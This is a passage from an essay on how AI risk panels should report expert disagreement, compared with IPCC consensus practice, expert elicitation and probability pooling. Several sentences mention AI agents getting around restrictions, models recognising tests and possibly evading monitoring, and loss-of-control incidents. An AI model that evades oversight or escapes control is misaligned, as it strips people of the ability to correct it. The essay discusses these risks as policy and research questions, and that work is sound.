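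Negotiators and lawmakers can also base their work on an agreed finding. The 2018 report found that, to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would need to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Patricia Espinosa, then the UN's climate chief, asked governments for plans to meet those two targets when she and other officials opened the 2021 session. *The Politics of Approval* describes how sentences from the summaries end up in ministers' speeches and negotiations in this way. Bommasani also connects the IPCC's reports with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, though both treaties had many other causes.

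AI law also needs agreed findings to build on. In the United States, the Biden administration required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and researchers still dispute whether computing power is a good measure of risk. An agreed finding on that question would help whoever drafts the next rule. If a report said only that some experts favour such thresholds and others do not, the drafter would have to choose, probably with less knowledge than the experts.

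The third benefit is that having to agree on a sentence gives authors a reason to question each other's weak arguments while they are still writing. If they only have to list their positions, they can leave those arguments alone. Work on climate sensitivity supports this to some extent. The newest climate models gave a wider spread of results than the previous generation, and a higher average. The authors compared the models with past warming and other evidence, and agreed on a range that was narrower than the models' and centred lower. If they had presented each model as one view among many, readers would have had to make sense of the spread themselves.

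An AI panel could attempt something similar. A member who trusts companies to catch misbehaviour in time would have to explain to the others how companies could still catch it in models that recognise when someone is testing them. A member who expects catastrophe would have to defend the assumption that future systems will resist correction. However, the group could agree too easily. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion.

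### Manufactured doubt

Supporters of agreed findings also worry that interested parties could exploit a list of differing views. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies, from the 1950s onwards, funded research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies could succeed without proving that cigarettes were safe, as long as the public and Congress believed that scientists were still arguing about it.

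Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who distributed research money for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, which questioned the evidence for global warming. Fossil fuel companies stood to benefit from these doubts. Journalists helped them by quoting one scientist from each side, a practice known as false balance when nearly all the specialists agree.

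This could happen with AI. A company that opposes a licensing law can quote the statement in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that some experts doubt AI will ever have the abilities needed for loss of control. A campaign group that wants to halt development can quote the passage on human extinction from the same page. Both quotations would be accurate. The report rarely indicates how many experts hold a view or how good their evidence is, so a minister has little to answer a selective quotation with.

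The tobacco companies exploited doubt about a conclusion that most of the relevant scientists had already accepted. AI researchers have not reached a shared conclusion about loss of control, so the comparison is weaker there. The history in *Merchants of Doubt* is a strong reason to report expert consensus plainly, but not to imply a consensus that doesn't exist. If a panel hid a real split behind an agreed warning, a company that found out could use the concealment to discredit the panel.

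Agreed text does not protect a report from attack. In 1995 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* reported that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Agreement on that sentence led critics to attack how the authors had reached it. The next year, in the *Wall Street Journal*, Seitz accused the scientists of corrupting peer review, because the lead author of one chapter had revised it after the governments' meeting. The revisions followed the IPCC's procedures, but few newspaper readers could have known that.

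The IPCC's rule on competing views partly addresses manufactured doubt without requiring a single conclusion. Authors have to include a view only if it has significant scientific or technical support, and they have to give the arguments. A lobbyist can still find a scientist to quote, but that scientist's view needs evidence to get into the report. The authors still decide what counts as significant, though, and they would probably disagree about that too in a field with as little settled evidence as AI risk.

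### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report, thinks AI has no organisation for forming a scientific consensus. He considers the report the best available synthesis of evidence and wants it to remain a synthesis. He argues that NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, should separately work out what AI scientists can agree on. He wrote his paper before the UN panel was formed, and its comparison includes the panel only in a footnote.

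He gives two main reasons for choosing NeurIPS. More than 16,000 people from many countries and specialities attended in person in 2024, so a consensus formed there would be hard to dismiss as the work of a clique. The conference also has a high scientific reputation, which might persuade policymakers to listen. He acknowledges that it relies heavily on AI industry funding and hopes that conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. That seems optimistic, since the companies would have a direct interest in its position on regulating them.

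Bommasani proposes starting with three pilots. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. The conference would also invite papers for a special track that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict. Finally, it would hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the event. These surveys would be particularly useful because they would measure expert consensus directly, which a negotiated text can't do.

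The subjects he proposes are technical questions that delay policy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but nobody has established which evaluations those are. Scientists could agree on which ones measure what they are supposed to and what they cost to run. He also suggests the dispute over computing thresholds. He leaves aside whether governments should regulate AI at all, which he thinks depends more on ideology.

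He considers the objection that AI researchers are too divided to produce agreed findings. By his account, some experts claim that AI will entirely displace human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained work in the IPCC. He adds that people with opposed forecasts can still agree on some things, such as the need for better ways to measure AI systems, or how to reduce an uncertainty. In the debate over publishing models openly, many now accept that the right question is how much risk publication adds to what already exists, though they still disagree about the answer.

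The second and third replies are convincing, but they address a different question. A government can fund better measurement without knowing whether AI will match human ability in 2030, but it still has to decide how urgently to prepare for that possibility. Bommasani himself notes that seeking consensus can make authors play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. So on timelines and loss of control, his case depends on the first reply, that AI researchers could do what climate scientists did.

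### What climate scientists agreed on in 1990

Critics of the comparison can answer that climate scientists had evidence that AI researchers lack. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that some gases trap heat, and could test this in a laboratory. Observatories had decades of temperature records. On this view, the IPCC could reach firm findings only because it had this evidence.

The first IPCC report allows a partial check. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 sorted its findings by how the authors knew them:

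| Heading in the 1990 summary | Example |
|---|---|
| "We are certain" | Human emissions are raising the level of greenhouse gases, which will warm the Earth's surface further |
| "We calculate with confidence" | Holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut in emissions of over 60% |
| "We predict", from current models | Without controls on emissions, about 0.3°C of warming per decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C |
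| "Our judgement" | The world has warmed by 0.3°C to 0.6°C in a century, which could be largely natural |

The last row shows that the authors thought the observed warming was broadly consistent with their models but no larger than natural variation could explain. They did not expect to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for "a decade or more". The findings on human influence then became firmer with each report, from "discernible" in 1995 to "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007, "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021, although the exact claim varied.

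So a panel can publish agreed findings before the main question is settled, and the critics are wrong if they mean otherwise. Climate scientists in 1990 agreed on what they did not know and named the sources of their uncertainty, such as clouds, oceans and ice sheets. Governments found this good enough to act on and signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC reported any discernible human influence on the climate. An AI panel could sort its findings under similar headings so that a minister can see which warnings rest on observed incidents and which on judgement.

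The critics are right about the basis for the 1990 findings listed under "we are certain". Climate scientists could be certain that more greenhouse gas would cause more warming because they understood the mechanism. Air trapped in Antarctic ice also showed that carbon dioxide and temperature had varied together for 160,000 years. AI researchers have measurements of what current systems can do and a growing list of incidents, but no tested theory that predicts when a more capable system will escape control. The mathematical models that come closest depend on disputed assumptions about the goals such systems will have. An AI panel could list under "we are certain" that agents sometimes get around restrictions, but not what will happen as they improve.

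Agreement within the IPCC in 1990 also came closer to expert consensus than agreement within an AI panel could today. In his foreword to the IPCC's full report, *Climate Change* (1990), John Houghton wrote that most of the active scientists in the field had taken part, including 170 contributors from 25 countries and another 200 reviewers. The UN's AI panel has 40 members, in a field whose main conference draws thousands. Even with the IPCC's broader participation, Houghton admitted that there was "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". The foreword does not describe these opinions, so readers could not tell from it whether the minority thought the danger was exaggerated or understated.

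The IPCC's slow pace is a further difficulty. Planning for its 2021 report began in 2017, and the cutoff for new studies came about six months before governments approved the summary. The climate changes little in six months, but at the pace the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would roughly double or triple in that time. An AI panel could shorten the process, but it would lose some of the review and bargaining that make an IPCC finding hard to disown.

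The IPCC also does not seek agreement on how much people will emit, although future warming depends on it. Allan and colleagues describe five emissions scenarios without judging how likely any of them is, then give the warming to expect under each. AI timelines depend partly on similar human choices, such as how much companies invest, so the four unweighted scenarios in the 2026 AI report are similar to IPCC practice. But the AI report does not give an agreed estimate of the risk under each scenario. Climate scientists could estimate the warming under each of theirs because they had a measured range for climate sensitivity. AI researchers have no equivalent figure for how the chance of losing control rises with a system's abilities.

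## The case for describing the range of views

In 2007 the IPCC could estimate how much seawater would expand as it warmed and how fast mountain glaciers would melt, but not how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea. Its published range for sea-level rise therefore assumed that this flow would stay about the same. People who want reports to describe a range of views still use this as their main example. They say the IPCC's authors agreed on a number by leaving out the part they could not agree on.

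### The 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by about 2100. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise it by about five metres, though probably over centuries or longer. The IPCC had relied on computer models for the ice sheets, but parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than the models predicted. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that the models covered neither process.

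According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), which drew on interviews with scientists working on the ice sheet, the report's authors had at least four options. They could use the models and warn readers about the flaws, or make several rough estimates by simpler methods and discuss how far to trust each one. They could also call their range a probable minimum. They chose the fourth option, which was to add up the contributions they knew how to calculate and assume that ice flow would hold roughly steady. Printing several estimates would have come closest to describing a range of views, but they decided against it partly because the research was new and had not yet been peer reviewed.

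The philosopher Dang (2023) writes in *Minority Reports* that the ice-sheet data were left out altogether to reach a consensus. That slightly overstates the omission, since the range included some ice flow at the rate already observed but no acceleration.

The omission made the future look safer. The IPCC's 2001 range was 9 to 88 centimetres, so anyone comparing the two summaries would have seen the top of the range fall to 59 centimetres, just as observations were giving scientists more reason to worry. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum. In passages that Grist reprinted, he and his colleagues argued that readers anchor on the numbers in a summary, and that the caveats are often cryptic or missing. They offered no survey of officials to show this, but it could easily happen if, for example, an engineer planning a sea wall copied the top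 of the range.

The IPCC's defenders could reply that the summary acknowledged the gap. It stated that larger values could not be excluded, and that the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow grew in line with temperature. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter to *Science* that called several of the criticisms misleading. Some of the IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. That seems fair, but readers still had to find the extra centimetres in the text and add them to the range themselves.

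Later IPCC reports raised the main range and described the remaining uncertainty about ice more fully:

| IPCC report | Main range for about 2100, with the highest emissions | What it added about the ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26 to 59 cm | Larger values cannot be excluded |
| 2013 | 52 to 98 cm | The collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019, on the oceans | 61 to 110 cm | Planners with little tolerance for risk may want to consider more than 110 cm |
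| 2021 | 63 to 101 cm | A rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, with low confidence |

The ranges are not exactly comparable because their scenarios and starting dates differ slightly. In 2021, Allan and colleagues drew the two-metre possibility as a dashed line above the likely range, and governments approved it. The line was based partly on expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting experts' probability estimates and their reasons. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had suggested that method for West Antarctica in 2007.

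A panel can report a severe outcome of low or unknown likelihood in an agreed text if its members agree to describe it that way. Critics of consensus can answer that coastal planners waited 14 years for the two-metre sea-level figure, and that other panels don't have to follow the IPCC's example.

### Severe outcomes and precaution

A government taking precautions needs to know about very severe outcomes, even if they are unlikely or their likelihood is unknown. Experts disagree most about these outcomes because they have the least evidence on them. A panel that reports only what all its members accept will therefore tend to omit or soften the information the government needs most. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought this had become the main problem by 2007, since the basic science of climate change no longer needed defending.

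van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, make the same argument about tipping points, thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly. Scientists could not agree how severe many of these changes would be, so the IPCC gave them less prominence than an official would want. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors think it better to plan for an extreme scenario that nobody can rule out than to meet it unprepared after ignoring the scientists who warned of it.

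The IPCC's chapters report competing views, as its rules require, but its summaries don't show where scientists disagree, so an official would have to read the whole report to find out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also leaves disagreement about loss of control out of its summary. Its writers did not need anyone's agreement, so ending the search for consensus would not be enough to get disagreement into a summary.

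The argument from precaution also does not justify reporting the full range of views. It is a good reason to tell ministers that some experts fear human extinction, but not that others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A panel could satisfy it by reporting one alarming possibility and warning how uncertain it is. The case for including the sceptics has to rest on accuracy, or on who should make the decision.

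### Whether climate assessments err towards caution

If consensus softens warnings, past assessments should have underestimated climate change more often than they overestimated it. Brysse and colleagues gathered studies that compared the IPCC's projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

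The IPCC's errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, a tendency Brysse and her colleagues call "erring on the side of least drama". But its first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and its later temperature projections were about right. It was also slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later review by ten specialists.

Some researchers think scientific assessments understate risks because scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. A false alarm can also hurt scientists. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more such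 press releases until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios had been worse than the ones in the IPCC's reports.

These comparisons cover only a few quantities, and some of the studies share data. People can also overstate what they show. When a newspaper article claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, replied on the fact-checking site Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Scientists may well have projected temperature accurately while being too cautious about ice.

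It is also uncertain how much of the caution comes from consensus. If most scientists individually understate a danger, a report on their range of views will understate it too. Brysse and her colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups, but they rely mainly on the sea-level case and ask for more research. The experts consulted for the 2026 report underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath even though no panel had to agree, but one forecast is weak evidence.

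Oreskes co-wrote both the study on caution and *Merchants of Doubt*. The two works are compatible, because companies can exaggerate doubt about a danger while scientists understate the danger.

### What governments removed in 2014

Governments can also remove material that the experts agree on. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and compared the groups' emissions. Some governments objected, and the final summary omits these figures, though the longer report keeps them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. By his account, one or two countries could get a sentence deleted because approval required everyone's consent.

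Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* describes two ways to understand such conflicts. Governments may be defending their interests, or they may disagree with the authors about where science ends and politics begins. Both probably apply here. A country's income is a fact, but sorting emissions by income suggests who should pay to reduce them.

The dispute is evidence against requiring government approval, but much weaker evidence against seeking agreement among experts. Governments do not have to approve the text of either AI report, so they cannot remove passages in this way. Members of a UN panel might still avoid a subject they expect powerful governments to dislike, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a deletion.

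### When experts read the same evidence differently

Another argument is that describing the range of views is more accurate. If competent experts interpret the same evidence differently, and the evidence doesn't show who is right, a panel that gives a single verdict claims more than anyone knows. To report the state of knowledge, the panel should give the competing interpretations and the reasons for each.

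Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, gives the example of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so a minister who read only one of these would have thought the question settled.

Experts can reach different conclusions even when they have the same data. Hulme cites an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams analysed one dataset to see whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If the organisers had asked only one team, or made all 29 agree on one conclusion, readers would not have known how much the answer depended on the choice of method.

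Panels sometimes hide such differences on purpose. Beatty, in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), studied a group of American scientists in the 1950s who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to weigh the value of consensus against the value of accurately reporting how much they disagreed. In passages quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, he suggests two motives for concealment. Experts may think a united front is good for the public, as parents may think it is for their children. They may also fear that open argument will make people doubt their competence, especially if they have no record of success. AI forecasters are in that position because most of their predictions about loss of control cannot be checked yet.

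The philosopher Miriam Solomon reached a similar view of medicine after studying the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Solomon argues that a consensus statement is premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when the evidence is clear. It helps only when the evidence is sufficient but people have not yet recognised what it shows. By that test, a panel has little reason to negotiate a verdict on the probability of losing control of AI.

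Other philosophers reply that panels can answer practical questions that ordinary research does not address. One such question is which safety evaluations a regulator should accept, so Solomon's argument applies better to forecasts than to the technical subjects that Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take up.

John Beatty and Alfred Moore take a middle position in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that to test its arguments properly, a group needs members who sincerely hold the minority view, and that these members may never be persuaded. The group should therefore seek agreement that it deliberated well enough for the majority's position to stand as the group's, even if some members still disagree with it. A minister would learn a lot from a dissenter who still thought a finding was wrong but said that colleagues had answered every objection seriously.

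Miller leaves open whether this is realistic. In the UN panel's disclaimer, members affirm broad agreement with the findings but do not say how the panel treated objections. The panel's 40 members also had little time to test each other's arguments because the schedule was tight.

### Trust after a mistake

A panel that presents unanimity as the source of its authority is easy to attack, because a single dissenter or error then seems to discredit the rest of its findings. Hulme observes that many critics of the IPCC share its defenders' assumption that good science ends in unanimity, and so think one dissenting scientist is enough to refute the panel.

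Van der Sluijs and colleagues wrote soon after the IPCC came under attack for wrongly suggesting, in its 2007 report, that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The mistake made front pages in early 2010. The researchers trace the strength of the reaction to the political role that governments had given the reports. In 20 years of Dutch parliamentary debates, ministers answered questions about uncertainty by pointing to the IPCC and the precautionary principle. Opponents of climate policy then found that they could influence policy most effectively by attacking the science, and the parties argued less about what the country should do. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) warns of a related problem in Europe, where people become disillusioned when politicians treat science as if it had a single voice.

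However, the glacier mistake is weak evidence for this argument, because it came from poor checking and a report describing a range of views could have repeated it. The Dutch history is only one case, and van der Sluijs and his co-authors acknowledge that consensus reports did not settle the political conflict in the United States either. Open disagreement may also reduce trust in a panel, as Beatty's scientists feared. Still, an AI panel should expect to be wrong fairly often, because its evidence goes out of date so quickly. A mistaken forecast will be easier to explain if the panel published the competing forecasts alongside it.

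### Who should choose between experts

Suppose two groups of AI researchers disagree about loss of control and no available evidence can settle the question. A government that follows the worried group may needlessly restrict a useful technology, while one that follows the sceptics may fail to prevent a disaster. Deciding which mistake would be worse is a political judgement that scientists have no special authority to make. A panel that chooses one verdict has partly made that judgement for the government, usually without saying so.

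Stirling therefore wants advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. For example, an AI panel could write that loss of control is unlikely if monitoring still works on models that recognise tests, and much more likely if such models learn to evade it. A minister who distrusts the first assumption would know what research to fund. Officials could also look for measures that make sense on either assumption, such as compulsory incident reporting.

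Stirling's main example is the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, which publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them. He also describes a 1999 study of genetically modified crops, funded by Unilever, in which he and his colleagues mapped how leading advisers ranked the options and how the rankings changed with the advisers' assumptions. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but when he presented them to the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, she was very positive about seeing the alternatives laid out. In 2003 he served on an official review of the same crops that also reported divergent views. He thinks reporting the divergence helped supporters and opponents work together, because neither side had to win outright.

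These examples show that open disagreement need not stop a government from making decisions, but they are less helpful on how a minister should choose between conflicting views. The Bank's committee consists of experts who vote, so it reaches a decision however much its members disagree. Mowlam liked the map, but Stirling does not describe a decision that it improved. Defenders of agreed findings rightly say that a minister usually knows less than the experts who disagree. Conditional advice makes the choice easier because the minister has to judge only a few assumptions instead of the whole field, but some of those assumptions are technical too.

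Even when scientists agree, ministers still have to choose a policy. Pearce, Grundmann and Hulme (2017), in *Beyond counting climate consensus*, argue that repeated efforts to prove a consensus on minimal claims, such as that humans cause global warming, distract people from more urgent questions of values and policy. A government could accept the UN panel's warning that AI safeguards are inadequate and still not know whether to slow development or spend more on safeguards.

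### False balance

The most serious objection to describing a range of views without weighting them is that it can create false balance, as some advocates of openness concede. Van der Sluijs and colleagues write that openness about ignorance can draw so much attention to minority interpretations that people forget what most scientists accept. They see the opposite weakness in consensus, which hides dissent.

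One of their own examples shows how easily this can happen. They thought the IPCC's summaries neglected the dispute over whether people or the sun had played the larger role in recent warming. By then the IPCC already rated human influence as very likely, and its later findings were firmer. Giving the sun equal space would have informed governments poorly and suited the oil industry.

Advocates have two main answers. Stirling wants reports to give the reasons and assumptions behind each view, which makes a weak position easier to recognise. Dang would have a group publish a minority view only if members who respond to evidence still hold it after discussion, and those members would sign it. She thinks signatures would deter special interests from using dissent to spread doubt, but accepts that this works only if those interests have not already captured the group. That condition is hard to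 meet in AI, where companies employ many of the leading researchers and fund much of the research. A panel would at least need to publish each dissenter's financial interests with the signature.

The objection to giving opposing views equal space is strong where the evidence clearly favours one side. No AI report should describe a debate over whether agents ever break instructions, because people have watched them do it. But nobody has shown which side the evidence favours on the chance of a severe loss of control, so equal space does not obviously misrepresent the evidence there. It may still mislead readers about how many experts hold each view. A report could correct that by including those numbers, without asking the experts to agree.

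### Speed

Experts need time to test each other's arguments and agree on precise wording. An IPCC cycle takes at least five years, while both AI reports are meant to appear annually. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, and a finding negotiated at the start would describe systems no longer in use. A panel that insists on agreement therefore has to publish late or accept vaguer wording. Writers who only describe the debate can add new evidence without renegotiating the text, as Bengio did when he added his note about o3 to the 2025 report.

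Describing a debate properly also takes time, because the writers have to find out what people think now and why. An expert's published view may be as outdated as the evidence behind it. The IPCC's trouble with sea level in 2007 came partly from its schedule. Soon afterwards, several scientists published estimates of the rise by 2100, some as high as two metres, but their papers missed the report's deadline. A quicker schedule might have allowed the report to include some of those estimates, even under the same rules on consensus.

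Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed something similar. They wanted small groups, perhaps in competing teams, to write short reports on particular dangers, and thought governments might need a full consensus assessment no more than once a decade. Competing teams would show ministers where independent experts differ, without requiring any team to describe views it rejects. The two AI reports could partly serve this purpose, but they are not really competitors because Bengio is involved in leading both.

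The UN panel has already tried the short format with its brief on loss of control, which it adopted in September 2026, about two months after the OpenAI incidents ended. This shows that 40 people can agree on a text quickly, at least when the text gives no estimate of the risk.

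## Proposals between the two: probabilities, reasons and recorded dissent

A panel of 40 experts would find it hard to agree on the probability of losing control of AI, but each member could give their own estimate and the reasons for it. A minister who read all 40 would learn much more than that experts disagree. Some proposals for AI reports build on this idea. Others would instead change who votes on a report, who can publish objections to it, or what the experts try to agree on.

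### Asking each expert for a number

Most forms of expert elicitation descend from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer questions separately. An organiser then shows them one another's answers without names, and they answer again. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the rest. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on automating the method, structured elicitation is now standard in high-stakes fields. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it in a 1990 study of reactor accidents, and Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used it in 2013 to study the ice sheets that the IPCC had struggled with.

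Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, want to bring the practice to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They follow the IDEA protocol, a version of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the first round, each expert studies the question and gives four numbers. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), lists these as a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence reduces this error.

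The experts then compare their answers and reasons. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that they do this to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question each other, and that they do not have to reach a consensus. On loss of control, for example, two experts might discover that only one had counted temporary incidents like the one at OpenAI. After the discussion, each expert answers again.

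The organiser also has to choose the experts. Specialists are not always good at prediction. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's claim that most experts did little better than chance, and reports that some non-experts match or beat them. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited both specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of prediction, for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. It now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and others every month, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

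Some organisers score their experts. Under a method that Roger Cooke set out in 1991, they include questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful and contain the right answer about as often as the experts claimed. Scores have not yet given ministers much help in deciding which experts to believe about AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were far more worried about AI than superforecasters, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

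An elicitation can also show which part of a risk experts disagree about, because the organiser can split the risk into steps and ask about each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts both see an 80% chance that AI systems will become able to escape control, and a 25% chance that a system that tried would succeed. But one sees a 50% chance that such systems would try and the other sees a 1% chance, so their overall estimates are 10% and 0.2%. The whole fiftyfold difference comes from whether the systems would try, so a government would know to fund research on that question.

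Murray and colleagues add that a claim that uses a word such as "significantly" is harder to prove wrong than a forecast that damages will rise tenfold. The UN panel's statement that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" has this weakness. But the researchers have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, which are common and cause losses that can be measured in dollars. They designed it to cover loss of control too, but there is no record of severe cases to check those estimates against.

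The method is also slow. One ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates and reasons from each expert, in at least two rounds, and took weeks or months. Murray and his colleagues are therefore trying language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with human experts'. In an earlier experiment that *Scalable Delphi* cites, models' ratings of scenarios had a positive bias and correlated only moderately with people's. Officials might also hesitate to use AI systems to estimate the risks of AI.

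With results like these, a report could print the exact event and period the experts considered, how the organiser chose the experts, how many gave each estimate, and their main reasons. It should also show how unsure each expert was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, which an account of rival camps would leave out. The panel's members also wrote 1.7 million words of reasons, so a report's writers would still have a lot of discretion over what to include.

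### Turning many numbers into one

An official who wants to compare a risk with the cost of reducing it will usually ask for a single number. Pooling produces one by combining several people's probabilities under a stated rule, but the choice of rule can determine what the government should do.

In this invented example, 40% of a panel's members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, another 40% at 5%, and the remaining 20% at 50%. The catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government can pay 3 units for a measure that would fully prevent it. If the government compares the price with the expected loss, which is the probability times 100, the measure is worth buying whenever the probability is above 3%.

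| Rule | What it does | Pooled probability | Expected loss | Worth 3 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds up the estimates and divides by the number of experts | About 12% | 12 units | Yes |
| Median | Takes the estimate of the expert in the middle | 5% | 5 units | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the root | About 1.9% | 1.9 units | No |

The mean is 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 12.04%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the three groups' odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Raising each to the power of its group's share and multiplying the results (0.001^0.4 × 0.053^0.4 × 1^0.2) gives pooled odds of about 0.019, which is a probability of 1.9%.

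The rules are sensitive to different panel members' estimates. Ten of the mean's twelve percentage points come from the one-fifth of the panel who put the chance at 50%. If the least worried group lowered its estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean would hardly change and the median would stay at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.8%.

The mean makes sense for a minister who believes that one of the groups is right and that each group's chance of being right equals its share of the panel. For that minister, there is a one in five chance that the true risk is 50%, which is enough by itself to justify the measure. The geometric mean of odds suits estimates that differ by factors of ten or more, because it treats a step from 0.1% to 1% as roughly equal to one from 1% to 10%. It also handles new evidence consistently, since doubling every expert's odds doubles the pooled odds.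 In this example, a discovery that did so would raise the pooled probability to 3.7%, enough to justify the measure. The median is easy to explain, and a few extreme answers cannot move it far.

Forecasters have not settled which average to use. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* favoured the geometric mean of odds as the default for this subject. In a discussion of the essay, a critic thought the writer had greatly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in that choice. The writer replied that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

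A report that said only "experts disagree" about this catastrophe would leave the minister to combine the estimates by instinct. If the panel negotiated instead, its members might settle on the middle position and report that "experts agree on 5%", a number that 60% of them had not chosen. Either way, the minister would not learn that the decision depends on the rule used to combine the estimates. A short table of the three groups and the three pooled results would make this clear.

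The example also assumes that everyone knows how well the measure works. If it only halved the risk, it would still be worth 3 units judged by the mean estimate, but no longer by the median. Policymakers therefore need an estimate of the measure's effect as well as a probability of catastrophe, and experts would probably disagree about that effect too.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

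The arithmetic is useful only if the estimates are well founded. Arvind Narayanan, the senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report who regards AI as a normal technology, doubts that they are. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability to human extinction from AI.

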